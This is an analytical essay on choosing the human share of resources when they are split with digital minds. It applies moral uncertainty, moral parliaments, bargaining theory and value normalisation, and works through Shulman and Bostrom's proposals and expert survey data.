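# Sizing a human and digital resource split with moral parliaments, bargaining and value normalisation

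## How much should go to humans and how much to digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally. Philosophers disagree about whether any existing software is close to being one. They have begun to ask what humans would owe such minds anyway, partly because digital minds need not share the limits of biological ones. Engineers could copy them, speed them up, or build them to enjoy life far more than any human does. If many digital minds come to exist, they and humans will draw on the same stock of energy, matter and space. The human share, written h, is the fraction of that stock that goes to humans. The problem is how large to make h when the people deciding are unsure, or disagree, about how much the well-being of digital minds counts relative to that of humans.

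### Beings that get more out of resources

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which defines a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. The idea descends from Robert Nozick's "utility monster" (1974), an imaginary creature that gains so much from every sacrifice by others that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think people could one day build such beings, by several independent routes.

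Cost of living is the most obvious of these. Hardware will probably become much cheaper to run than a human body, and a digital mind doesn't need housing or transport in the human sense. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life.

Another route is speed, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Given enough hardware, a digital mind with human-like abilities might think thousands of times faster than a human. If experienced time is what matters morally, it could live thousands of years in one calendar year. Doubling the speed takes roughly double the hardware, and more than that near the limits of the technology. But a digital mind could still buy more life at a nearly steady price, which humans mostly cannot do.

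Shulman and Bostrom also note that evolution limited human pleasure. Hunger regulates our enjoyment of food, and boredom and tolerance reduce our enjoyment of almost everything else, because these limits helped our ancestors reproduce. A designer could create digital minds without them.

They also list copying as a route, but here the argument is weaker. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for the consultancy Arb Research, objects that a large population need not be an efficient one. A trillion digital minds might enjoy more total well-being than all humans do, even if each got less from a kilowatt-hour than a human would. The division of resources depends on the well-being each unit yields, so a large digital population doesn't by itself justify a small h.

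Copying creates a problem for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a state pays everyone an equal basic income and digital minds qualify. As they multiply, the payment falls, eventually below what a human needs to survive. The post replies that many states already pay disabled people more because they need more, and few call this unfair to everyone else, so equal treatment may not require equal payments. That seems right, but it leaves open how much more humans could claim on grounds of need when the same money would keep many digital minds alive.

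### Three policies and a number without a rule

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing everything:

- (A) Humans get 100%, so h = 1.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%, so h = 0.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%, so h = 0.0001.

They say that (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B), the best of the three, for a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. They also say that (C) may be 90% or more as desirable as (A) from an "ordinary human perspective", because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. For example, if total wealth grew a millionfold (an invented figure), 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humanity has now.

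The utilitarian percentage is nearly arithmetic. If well-being rises in proportion to resources, giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources gives up a ten-thousandth of the value. The human percentage is a guess about what people could do with vast wealth, and Shulman and Bostrom offer it tentatively. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they never explain their reasoning. Presumably they assume diminishing returns, so that more resources add little once everyone is very well off. But returns might not diminish so fast. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people with different values could still reach a very good future, notes that someone could coherently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

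Even if we accept both percentages, 0.01% is only an example. Shulman and Bostrom do not derive it from a rule, and the comparison does not favour it over nearby values. They say only that it is attractive, in advance, to make (A) and (B) less likely in exchange for a better chance of (C). If h rises to 0.1%, the total utilitarian still gets about 99.9% of the best outcome, and humans get ten times as much. Whether that change is worth making depends on how one weighs a small loss on the utilitarian view against a gain of unknown size on the other.

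In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the three policies and suggest some minimum levels for humanity, which they describe as plausible but progressively harder to defend. One is a fantastically good life for everybody. A more ambitious one is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, or 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. The most ambitious is that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction, for example 10%. The two percentages differ by a factor of 12,500 and no formula connects them, so anyone defending a particular h has to explain what it follows from.

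### Two views, and how strongly to believe them

Two moral views are enough to set up the problem. A human-centred view ranks outcomes by how well humans fare. An impartial view counts equal well-being equally, whoever has it.

Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument for the human-centred view, that communities or species may put their own members first, much as states spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. They also warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. A principle of favouring those closest to us might not even favour humans, since someone may have closer ties to a digital assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

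Another defence of putting humans first is that we have duties only to those who already exist. This is a reason not to create super-beneficiaries at our own expense, but it gives humans no priority once super-beneficiaries exist. Shulman and Bostrom say that the simplest utilitarian version of the impartial view implies that if super-beneficiaries exist and humans are no longer useful to them, humans should transfer all their resources to them and perish.

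Someone who finds both views partly convincing faces moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the term for uncertainty about moral rather than descriptive matters. A decision-maker could know exactly how much well-being each split would produce, and for whom, and still not know which to choose.

Their framework describes this person's situation with two kinds of number. A credence is a degree of belief in a moral view, from 0 to 1. If p is the credence in the human-centred view and there are only two views, the credence in the impartial view is 1 − p. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral theory. Some theories only rank options, while others also determine how the gaps between options compare, so that numbers can represent those gaps.

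The three policies make a small illustration. Give each view's best policy a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0, and take the 90% and 99.99% at face value:

| Policy | Human share (h) | Human-centred view | Impartial view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (C) | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |

The numbers in a column have meaning only relative to each other. Multiplying the whole impartial column by a thousand would leave the theory it represents unchanged. So we can't tell from the table whether the step from 0 to 1 in one column is as big, morally, as the step from 0 to 1 in the other. Comparing the sizes of those steps is called an intertheoretic comparison, and it causes much of the difficulty in choosing h.

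Under "my favourite theory", the rule of acting on whichever view seems more likely, a tiny change in credence could move the human share from everything to nothing, because the rule would choose (A) at p = 0.51 and (B) at p = 0.49. It would also never choose (C), which scores near the top in both columns. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the general objection that the rule depends only on credences and not on how much is at stake on each view.

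Shulman and Bostrom briefly discuss the alternatives when they consider uncertainty about the value of creating new lives. They say that, depending on how one handles this uncertainty, one might devote all resources to super-beneficiaries while thinking this is probably a mistake, or set some aside for existing humans while thinking it would probably be better not to. They find setting some aside more plausible, but don't say how much.

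### Uncertainty, disagreement and power

Strictly speaking, only an uncertain mind has a credence. But the same formulas work for any weights that add up to 1, and people use them in morally quite different situations. Take p = 0.6.

For a single unsure decision-maker, a 60% weight means 60% confidence that the human-centred view is correct. Nobody else has to hold either view. A good argument can change her confidence quickly, and MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the weight should be the confidence she actually has or the confidence she ought to have. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat her situation as something like a group's, because she is in conflict with herself but can act only as a whole. The "players" in their bargaining model are moral theories, which they acknowledge is a metaphor. Theories can't leave a negotiation, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen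 if the talks failed, and whoever applies the model has to choose a fallback point that gives sensible results.

Suppose an assembly has a hundred members, sixty certain of the human-centred view and forty certain of the impartial one. Here 0.6 is the share of members who hold the human-centred view, not anyone's confidence in it. Using it as a weight requires a further premise about fairness, such as that each person should have an equal say, and a decision about who belongs in the assembly. Shulman and Bostrom observe that democratic principles would give political control to digital minds once they formed an enormous majority. If those minds held the impartial view, each new batch of copies would lower p even if no human changed their mind.

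People who disagree about morality can also trade. Ord's *Moral Trade* uses the term for exchanges that both sides think make the world better, each by its own moral views. In Forethought's example, most people turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, a smaller group of total utilitarians gets all the other galaxies within reach, and each group ends up with nearly everything it hoped for. This split has the same structure as policy (C), and it follows from what each side happens to value, without anyone assigning a probability to either morality.

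In a contest between parties with real power, 0.6 would be the human-centred side's chance of winning if both sides fought on. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a similar contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of total victory, worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so fighting is worth 50 to each on average. A deal that spares the species the ecologists care about most, while removing much of the suffering, might be worth 60 to each. Tomasik says that the odds of victory set the terms of the deal, and that these odds probably depend on money, political support and technology. He accepts that such compromises amount to "might makes right", and sees no way to avoid this.

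Shulman and Bostrom are less comfortable with using weights based on bargaining power to compare the preferences of very different minds. They grant the approach one advantage, which is that super-beneficiaries could not dominate beyond their actual power. But they think it comes "perilously close" to might makes right, and that it offers no guidance to anyone who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining position. When dividing resources between humans and digital minds, the vulnerable party could change over time. Humans who own all the hardware could start by keeping nearly everything, but if digital minds later outnumber and outthink them, the same principle would leave humans with very little.

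The value of p can differ enormously between these situations. Imagine a philosopher with 10% confidence in the human-centred view, in a country where 90% of voters hold it and its supporters control all the computers. Then p is 0.1 as a measure of her confidence, 0.9 as a share of voters and close to 1 as a measure of power. Shulman and Bostrom's case for (C) draws on all three, citing hedging against moral error, reflecting moral pluralism, game-theoretic considerations and realpolitik. This breadth makes it easier to endorse a compromise in general terms, since people can support it for different reasons, but to calculate a share, someone has to choose which p to put into the formula.

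The formulas fall into a few families. Proportional division gives each view control of a share of the resources equal to its credence. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) endows the imaginary representatives of each theory this way before they bargain. In a moral parliament, delegates represent the theories and hold seats in proportion to credence. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024) credits this idea to Bostrom and others. The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the largest credence-weighted product of the theories' gains over having no agreement. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the default that MacAskill and colleagues defend, means weighting each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and choosing the option with the highest total. If the theories have no common unit, normalisation first rescales their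 scores so that some statistic, such as the range or the variance, is the same for each theory. All of these methods except proportional division require knowing how each view rates every possible human share, but Shulman and Bostrom's comparison covers only three shares.

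## Describing how each moral view values the human share

To score the shares in between, we need a value function for each view, which is a formula that turns any h into a number. We call this function u_H for the human-centred view and u_I for the impartial view. Both use the earlier scale, from 0 for the worst split to 1 for the best.

Gambles give the values between 0 and 1 a meaning. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) counts a near-best future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than the other future for certain. Similarly, u_H = 0.9 means that, on the human-centred view, the share is exactly as good as a 90% chance of humans getting everything and a 10% chance of their getting nothing. Some moral views don't fit this scheme because they treat certain outcomes as impossible to compare. Non-consequentialists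 can still use it, since someone can rank outcomes without thinking we must always bring about the best one.

### The impartial view as a straight line

Suppose humans turn each unit of resources into W units of well-being, and digital minds turn it into D units. With one unit of resources in total, well-being at a human share h is

D(1 − h) + Wh = D − (D − W)h

If D is greater than W, this line slopes down from D, when digital minds have everything, to W, when humans do. Subtracting W and then dividing by D − W gives

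u_I = 1 − h

Shulman and Bostrom note that adding or subtracting a constant, like rescaling, leaves choices unchanged. The short formula therefore ranks shares, and gambles over shares, exactly as the long one does.

Human well-being still counts in full here. An all-human world scores 0 because it is the worst split available, not because it is worthless. In the earlier example, the same energy buys one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. If all those months are equally good, D is 120 times W, and an all-human world contains 1/120 of the well-being of an all-digital one.

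The rescaling discards the size of the efficiency gap between digital minds and humans. The formula is the same whether digital minds are 10% more efficient or a thousand times more efficient. The size of the gap affects how much is at stake on the impartial view, so it matters when comparing views, but it can't change how the impartial view ranks the shares. If D were smaller than W, though, the line would slope the other way and the impartial view would favour giving humans everything.

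The line is straight because each unit of resources adds the same well-being as the last. An impartial view could instead put a ceiling on total value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. The universe probably contains so many other civilisations that ours can change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range.

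They also think that the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all other uses. This complicates the meaning of D. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values only achievement could both hold linear impartial views, yet each could consider the other's ideal digital population nearly worthless. So u_I = 1 − h assumes that the digital minds live the kind of life the view values.

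### Three curves for the human-centred view

For the human-centred view, Shulman and Bostrom supply a single point: humans with 0.01% of resources may do "90+%" as well as humans with everything. Many curves pass through that point. A simple one is

u_H = (1 + k)h / (h + k), with k = 1/90,000

The constant k controls how early the curve levels off. When h equals k, about 0.0011%, humans have half of the achievable value. The factor 1 + k, which is very close to 1, makes u_H equal 1 when h = 1. Setting u_H to 0.9 at h = 0.0001 gives a k of roughly 1/89,990, which rounds to 1/90,000.

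This is a saturating view, meaning extra resources soon add almost no value. The base case combines it with the linear impartial view. The base case is only illustrative, and Shulman and Bostrom's "90+%" is also consistent with a curve that levels off even earlier.

One rival is the power curve u_H = h^0.0114, which also gives a value of 90% when h is 0.01%. Every tenfold increase in h raises the value by 2.7%, however much humans already have. Another rival is the linear human-centred view, u_H = h. Someone might hold it because they want as many flourishing humans as possible and think each additional one matters as much as the last.

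These are the values on each formula, as percentages of the maximum:

| Human share (h) | Impartial view | Human-centred, base case | Human-centred, power curve | Human-centred, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 99.999% | 47.4% | 87.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.99% | 97.4% | 10% |

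The base case and the power curve give the same value at a human share of 0.01% but differ at almost every other share. Raising h from 1% to 10% lowers value on the impartial view by 9 percentage points. It raises value on the human-centred view by 0.1 points in the base case and 2.5 points on the power curve. Most methods for choosing h weigh gains on one view against losses on the other, so the steepness of the curve matters more than its value at 0.01%.

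To help decide which curve is closer to what they believe, someone can ask whether it would be better for humans to have 0.001% of everything for certain or to toss a coin for everything or nothing. On the base case the coin toss is slightly better, because the certain share is worth 47.4% of the value of having everything and the coin toss is worth 50%. On the power curve the coin toss is much worse. Most people probably have no firm opinion about shares this small, which is a reason to try more than one curve.

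### What both views can achieve together

Each h can be plotted as a point on a graph with human-centred value on the horizontal axis and impartial value on the vertical axis. Together the points form a frontier, which shows the highest value achievable on one view for a given value on the other. In the base case, the frontier starts at the top left, where digital minds have everything, and runs almost flat along the top edge. It turns sharply just short of the top right corner, where value would be 100% on both views, then falls almost vertically to the bottom right, where humans have everything.

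This frontier is symmetric, which isn't obvious when one formula is a curve and the other a straight line. Replacing h with 1 − u_I in the formula for u_H and rearranging gives

(1 + k)(u_H + u_I − 1) = u_H × u_I

Swapping u_H and u_I leaves the equation unchanged, so the two halves of the frontier are mirror images. A human share of 0.01% yields 90% on the human-centred view and 99.99% on the impartial one. At a human share of about 10%, the two percentages swap. (Bostrom and Shulman's most ambitious suggestion for present-day humanity was also 10%, though they arrived at it differently.) At the midpoint, about h = 0.33%, both views reach 99.67%.

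The symmetry comes from the formula chosen to fit Shulman and Bostrom's figure and has no moral significance. The power curve's frontier is lopsided, and its two values are equal at about h = 3.7%, where both are 96.3%. With a linear human-centred view, the frontier is a straight diagonal, and an even split of resources gives each view 50%. Moving along that diagonal takes from one view exactly what it gives the other. Forethought similarly says that trade is especially unlikely to benefit both sides when both sides' values are linear in resources. Mutual gains are still possible if some use of resources serves both sides at once, such as creating beings who are both very blissful and very wise, but a formula that depends only on h can't represent this.

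### Whether human-centred value levels off

The case for saturation begins with personal consumption. Forethought expects the people who decide how society goes after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, and says the value people get from spending on themselves typically diminishes fast. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any one time, free to live almost as they please, with war over and nature restored. It would fit inside our solar system, and it's hard to see what those people would lack.

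Linear views also have disturbing implications about risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Similarly, the linear human-centred view in the table treats a guaranteed 0.01% of resources for humans as equal to a one in 10,000 chance that they get everything, and nothing otherwise. Few people who put humanity first would take that bet.

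The best argument for a linear human-centred view is that more resources can support more people, even if, as argued above, each person can use only so much. If the value of lives adds up, a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation confined to one solar system.

Forethought adds some less high-minded reasons why human wants might not run out. Besides longer lives, people could want thousands of copies of themselves, collections of galaxies, or more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. As weak evidence, it estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what a 5% return on their roughly $16 trillion would bring in. This suggests that even very rich people still have other things they would rather do with their money.

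But this evidence is about what people want, while a human-centred morality is about how well they fare. Owning a thousandth galaxy may do nothing for its owner's well-being. Positional goods, whose value depends on having more than others, raise a further problem. A larger h moves nobody up the ranking if the rivals are other humans, and if the rivals are digital minds, humans with 0.01% are far behind however comfortable they are. A human-centred view could reasonably give such ambitions little weight, but additional happy human lives are harder to dismiss. So the choice between saturating and linear versions depends mainly on whether one cares only about how well humans fare or also about how many there are.

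The value of the share also depends on what humans would have without it. In the base case, humans get nothing at h = 0, so the first small slice is very valuable because it keeps everyone alive. Forethought observes that once people are very rich, their preferences for additional goods may be close to linear. If some other arrangement already guaranteed every human a comfortable life, the value of an additional share might saturate much more slowly.

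The right k also depends on what h is a share of. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our civilisation could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. If h is a share of all of them, 0.01% is two million galaxies. The base-case curve then needs about 222,000 galaxies to reach half of its maximum, and it values the Milky Way alone at less than 0.001% of the maximum. Anyone who thinks that a common-sense utopia filling the Milky Way would be nearly ideal for humans needs a much smaller k, about two million times smaller if they rate that utopia at 90%. By this standard, the base case is generous to humans. The power curve that also reaches 90% at h = 0.01% values the Milky Way at about 76% of the maximum.

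Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible moral views are easy to satisfy. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe still leaves a nearly straight line, as above, although a human-centred view may escape this argument because alien lives wouldn't count towards its total. A low ceiling on the difference our own civilisation makes would produce saturation, but it can lead to strange choices between gambles. Someone with such a view might reject a gamble even though it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some, than the alternative.

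On a view that tallies good and bad things separately and caps only the good total, u_H could peak and then fall as h grows. Once humans have enough resources to approach the cap, a larger h adds almost no good, but even a tiny rate of suffering keeps adding to the bad total as the population grows. None of the three curves allows for this, because all of them assume that more resources for humans are never worse on a human-centred view.

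### What experts expect of super-beneficiaries

The impartial line depends on digital minds using resources more efficiently than humans. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts a related question in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and participants considered only those with roughly human or greater capacity for welfare.

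Caviola and Saad asked participants what share of digital minds' total welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, ten years after the first digital mind is created. Participants were told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The most common answer was 0% and the mean was 23.1%. The main text gives a median of 7.5%, while the appendix gives 10.0%, based on 45 answers. With either median, at least half of the participants expected a share of 10% or less.

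Their doubts were partly about timing and money. Some expected technical barriers, or thought companies would have no reason to build such minds when smaller ones were cheaper and easier to manage. Others suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's welfare" has no clear meaning. A minority gave much higher figures. One argument was that even a few minds with such large capacities would account for most of the welfare, so the true share is probably either very small or very large. If so, a median near 10% is more a compromise between two scenarios than an outcome anyone should expect.

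These answers are limited evidence about the impartial line, because the survey asked about each mind's capacity for welfare, not its efficiency, which is welfare per unit of resources. A digital mind with human capacity that runs on a hundredth of a human's energy is a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, but it falls far short of the survey's threshold. A mind with 1,000 times a human's capacity that uses a million times the energy passes the threshold but is less efficient than a human. A participant could therefore answer 0% and still think that D is far greater than W.

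Participants' forecasts of digital welfare bear more directly on the line's direction. On a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, their mean rating for the total welfare of digital minds after ten years was 4.4, slightly above neutral, and 20% expected it to be negative. If digital lives were bad on balance and human lives good, an impartial view would favour giving humans everything. Participants worried that developers would neglect welfare or that training would cause suffering. Developers might be able to fix such problems, so these worries are at least as much a reason to improve digital lives as to increase h.

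In *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios*, Caviola and Saad (2025) warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Most participants were connected to communities that take the idea seriously, such as effective altruism. Caviola and Saad also couldn't tell whether the sceptics about super-beneficiaries had rejected the published arguments or just hadn't come across them. In the questionnaire, they planned to repeat the survey every year, which would show whether opinions were changing.

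### Setting the credences

We still need to choose p, the credence in the human-centred view. Since p should measure only moral doubt, it helps to fix the facts first. Suppose you know that certain digital minds are conscious, enjoy their lives and get 120 times as much well-being from each unit of energy as humans do. Then p is how likely you think it is that humans should still come first.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Anyone who accepts this principle should lower their credence in versions of the human-centred view that rest on biology alone. But the principle doesn't settle how to treat digital minds that are very unlike us, and it doesn't rule out special duties to one's own community.

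Some views that seem intermediate belong on the impartial side. A person might count a digital mind's well-being at a tenth of a human's. Even at that weight, digital minds in the example would produce 12 times as much weighted well-being per unit of energy as humans, so this person's rescaled value function is still 1 − h.

A common mistake is to count one view twice. As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill divide credence equally among three utilitarian views, two of which have the same upper limit on value. The common-sense utopia scores 0.8 under each of those two and 0.0001 under the unlimited view, so the average is about 0.53. If the unlimited view instead gets half the credence and the two limited views share the other half, the average falls to 0.40, even though there is no new ethical argument. To avoid this, one can first decide how much credence the human-centred view deserves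 as a whole, then divide it among the versions. Someone with p = 0.6, for example, might assign 0.5 to the saturating version and 0.1 to the linear one. These two should stay separate because they disagree so much about h.

Doubt about whether AI systems are conscious is easy to confuse with moral doubt, but it is doubt about the facts and belongs inside the impartial view. Suppose a woman is certain of the impartial view but only 70% confident that the digital minds in question feel anything. Her doubt multiplies D by 0.7, so if conscious digital minds would be 120 times as efficient as humans, the expected ratio is 84. The impartial view still favours h = 0, and would until her confidence fell below 1 in 120. If she treated her doubt as moral and set p = 0.3, proportional division would give humans 30% of everything. She may find it reckless to give everything to beings that might feel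 nothing. That would be a reason to question whether she should simply maximise expected well-being, but it wouldn't make her 30% confident that humans matter more.

Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median estimate of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, but for the same reason, this doesn't imply a 10% credence in the human-centred view. The mistake is harder to spot when p stands for a share of voters. Forethought notes that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A voter who wants humans to keep everything because she thinks computers can't feel may hold the impartial view, and a discovery about consciousness could change her vote without changing her moral view.

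Some doubts are hard to classify. Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it is that a computer system could have welfare without any subjective experience, for example because it has desires that can go unmet, and the median answer was 10%. This question is partly about what makes a life go well, so no brain scan or experiment could settle it alone. But it isn't about whether humans come first, so it should affect the impartial view's estimate of D, not p.

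## Dividing in proportion to credence

The simplest rule for turning p into a human share is to make them equal, so that h = p. Someone with 10% credence in the human-centred view reserves 10% of all resources for humans, someone with 50% reserves half, and someone with 90% reserves 90%. The rule ignores the value functions, so it gives the same shares whatever the curves look like. The curves only show how good the result is on each view. As an illustration, these are the values when h = p, as percentages of each view's maximum:

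| Credence and human share | Impartial view | Human-centred, base case | Human-centred, power curve | Human-centred, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.99% | 97.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.999% | 99.2% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 90% |

Dividing resources in proportion to credence applies the same rule to both views, but can satisfy them very unequally. In the base case, even someone who is 99.99% sure of the impartial view gives humans enough resources to achieve 90% of the human-centred maximum. Someone who is 99.99% sure of the human-centred view gives digital minds 0.01% of resources, which achieves only 0.01% of the impartial maximum.

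Dividing in proportion to credence is hard to manipulate by relabelling views. If the credence in human-centred views, p = 0.6, consists of 0.5 in a saturating view and 0.1 in a linear one, both parts go to humans and their share, h, is still 60%.

### What each theory owns

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start with Jane, a donor who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, a response they call Proportionality.

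They admit that Jane's case is favourable, because the two charities don't interfere with each other and the donation is important on both theories compared with her other decisions. When projects do interfere, a proportional split can be useless. Suppose Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Buying malaria nets would be better on both theories. In the paper's numbers, the split is worth 0 on each theory and the nets are worth 3.

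For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory has an imaginary representative, who owns a share of Jane's resources equal to Jane's credence in the theory. Representatives may spend their shares however they like, and they sign a contract only if both do better than they would alone. Otherwise, each spends her share as her theory recommends. In the fertility case, the representatives would agree to buy nets. In the soup-kitchen case they have nothing to offer each other, so Jane splits her money. If humans and digital minds each spent part of their share on weapons against the other, an agreement to disarm would likewise leave both better off.

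The property-rights approach is closely related. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives the example of a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Each theory has a representative who is certain that it is true. The representatives own 60% and 40% of the banker's donations, and they can spend their shares in any way open to her, or trade.

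Lloyd argues for ownership by analogy with how societies handle scarcity. If the banker had unlimited money, she could fund both causes fully and her moral uncertainty would cause no trouble. Societies face the same problem when people want more than there is, and property rights and markets are one solution. Each person starts with a fair share, and voluntary trades then leave both sides better off by their own standards. Lloyd thinks a moral theory's fair share is proportional to the banker's credence in it.

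Plant developed his version, internal bargaining, less formally. You divide yourself into sub-agents, each fully committed to one theory, and give them your time as well as your money. He argues mainly that this gives sensible answers in many kinds of case. When sub-agents would undo each other's work, they often find a compromise, although a sub-agent with £1,000 may not bother to bargain with one that has £1. When their projects are unrelated, they divide the resources between them.

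Plant also likes that proportional division protects against fanaticism, where a theory that is very unlikely to be true controls a decision because, on that theory, an enormous amount is at stake. Suppose you have 1% credence in a view on which giving everything to digital minds is astronomically important, and 99% in the human-centred view. Proportional division gives digital minds 1% of the resources, however high the stakes are on the first view.

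### A precedent in philanthropy

Large donors already do something similar. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) discussed how the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, should choose between causes when the choice depends on highly debatable questions. One such question was whether chickens have almost no moral significance compared with humans or at least 1–10% as much. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind several worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions. Open Philanthropy stressed that this didn't mean dividing the money evenly.

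Open Philanthropy later considered a plan closer to the property-rights model. It would give X% of its capital to a "bucket" for doing the most good from a long-term perspective and Y% to one for doing the most good from a near-term perspective. Causes would then be chosen separately within each bucket. Credence in each worldview would help set the percentages.

*Worldview Diversification*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists four worldviews, which prioritise global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as humans. Coefficient Giving generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, because it doubts that they share a scale for comparing their results. It accepts that this fails to maximise impact by any single standard and doesn't claim to have a precise formula.

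Coefficient Giving's precedent supports dividing resources, but it gives much weaker support to h = p. Its worldviews mix moral and factual assumptions, whereas p measures only moral doubt. Coefficient Giving also gives reasons to diversify that have nothing to do with entitlement. The first is diminishing returns, since the best opportunities within each worldview run out. In the base case, this would be a reason to give humans a small share, not half of everything. The second is that diversifying makes it easier to change course when beliefs change. That helps a foundation that makes new grants every year, but not people who must divide the galaxies once and permanently.

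### Dividing one uniform resource

In the base case with p = 50%, the human-centred representative owns half of everything, but 0.01% would be enough for 90% of her maximum. The other 49.99% adds only about 10 percentage points on her view, but it would add 49.99 points on the impartial view if she gave it to the impartial representative.

The two representatives can't make a deal here, because the impartial one has nothing to offer except more of the same resource. If she gives some back, she reverses part of the transfer she wanted, and if she gives nothing back, the human-centred representative loses. Any change in h improves the outcome on one view and worsens it on the other, so the 50–50 split is already efficient in the economist's sense, which requires only that nobody can gain without someone else losing.

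Gambles don't make both representatives better off either. The impartial representative gains only if the average human share falls below 50%, and on the base-case curve any such gamble is worse for the human-centred representative than a certain 50%.

All this depends on her owning her half outright. If a coin toss would otherwise decide who got everything, a certain share of about 0.0011% would be as good to her as the toss, so she would accept anything above that. Lloyd objects to making shares depend on risk aversion. In his example, one side has a 60% chance of controlling all the money. If the value it places on a share is proportional to the share's square root, it would accept 36% for certain, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's appropriate share should shrink because the theory is more cautious about risk.

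The human-centred view's representative is cautious because humans gain little from resources beyond the first small share. Someone could reasonably think that this bears on how much humans should get, whatever they think about risk. The choice of starting point matters less if both views are linear, because the Nash formula then also gives h = p when bargaining starts from the lottery.

### Trading near resources for distant ones

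Trade becomes possible when the resources differ. In one of Lloyd's examples, two equally credible theories share 100 units of money now and another 100 later. One theory puts most value on a project available only now, and the other puts most value on a project available only later. If the theories' representatives split the money equally both times, each scores 750. If each representative instead controls all the money in the round when its theory's preferred project is available, each scores 1,100.

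Distance could do the same for humans and digital minds. Suppose that 1% of all resources are near Earth and 99% are distant. The human-centred view values only the near ones, perhaps because humans want to stay close to home, and the impartial view values them all equally. At p = 50%, each representative starts with half of each kind, or 0.5% near and 49.5% distant.

The human-centred representative can swap all her distant resources for the other side's near ones. Humans then have everything near Earth, so h = 1%, and digital minds have the remaining 99%. The human-centred representative now has twice as much of what she cares about, and value on the impartial view rises from 50% to 99% of its maximum.

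The same full swap is available at p = 10% or p = 90%, and it ends with h = 1%. The starting shares affect who gains more, but not the outcome. The swap benefits both sides at any credence above 1% and below 100%.

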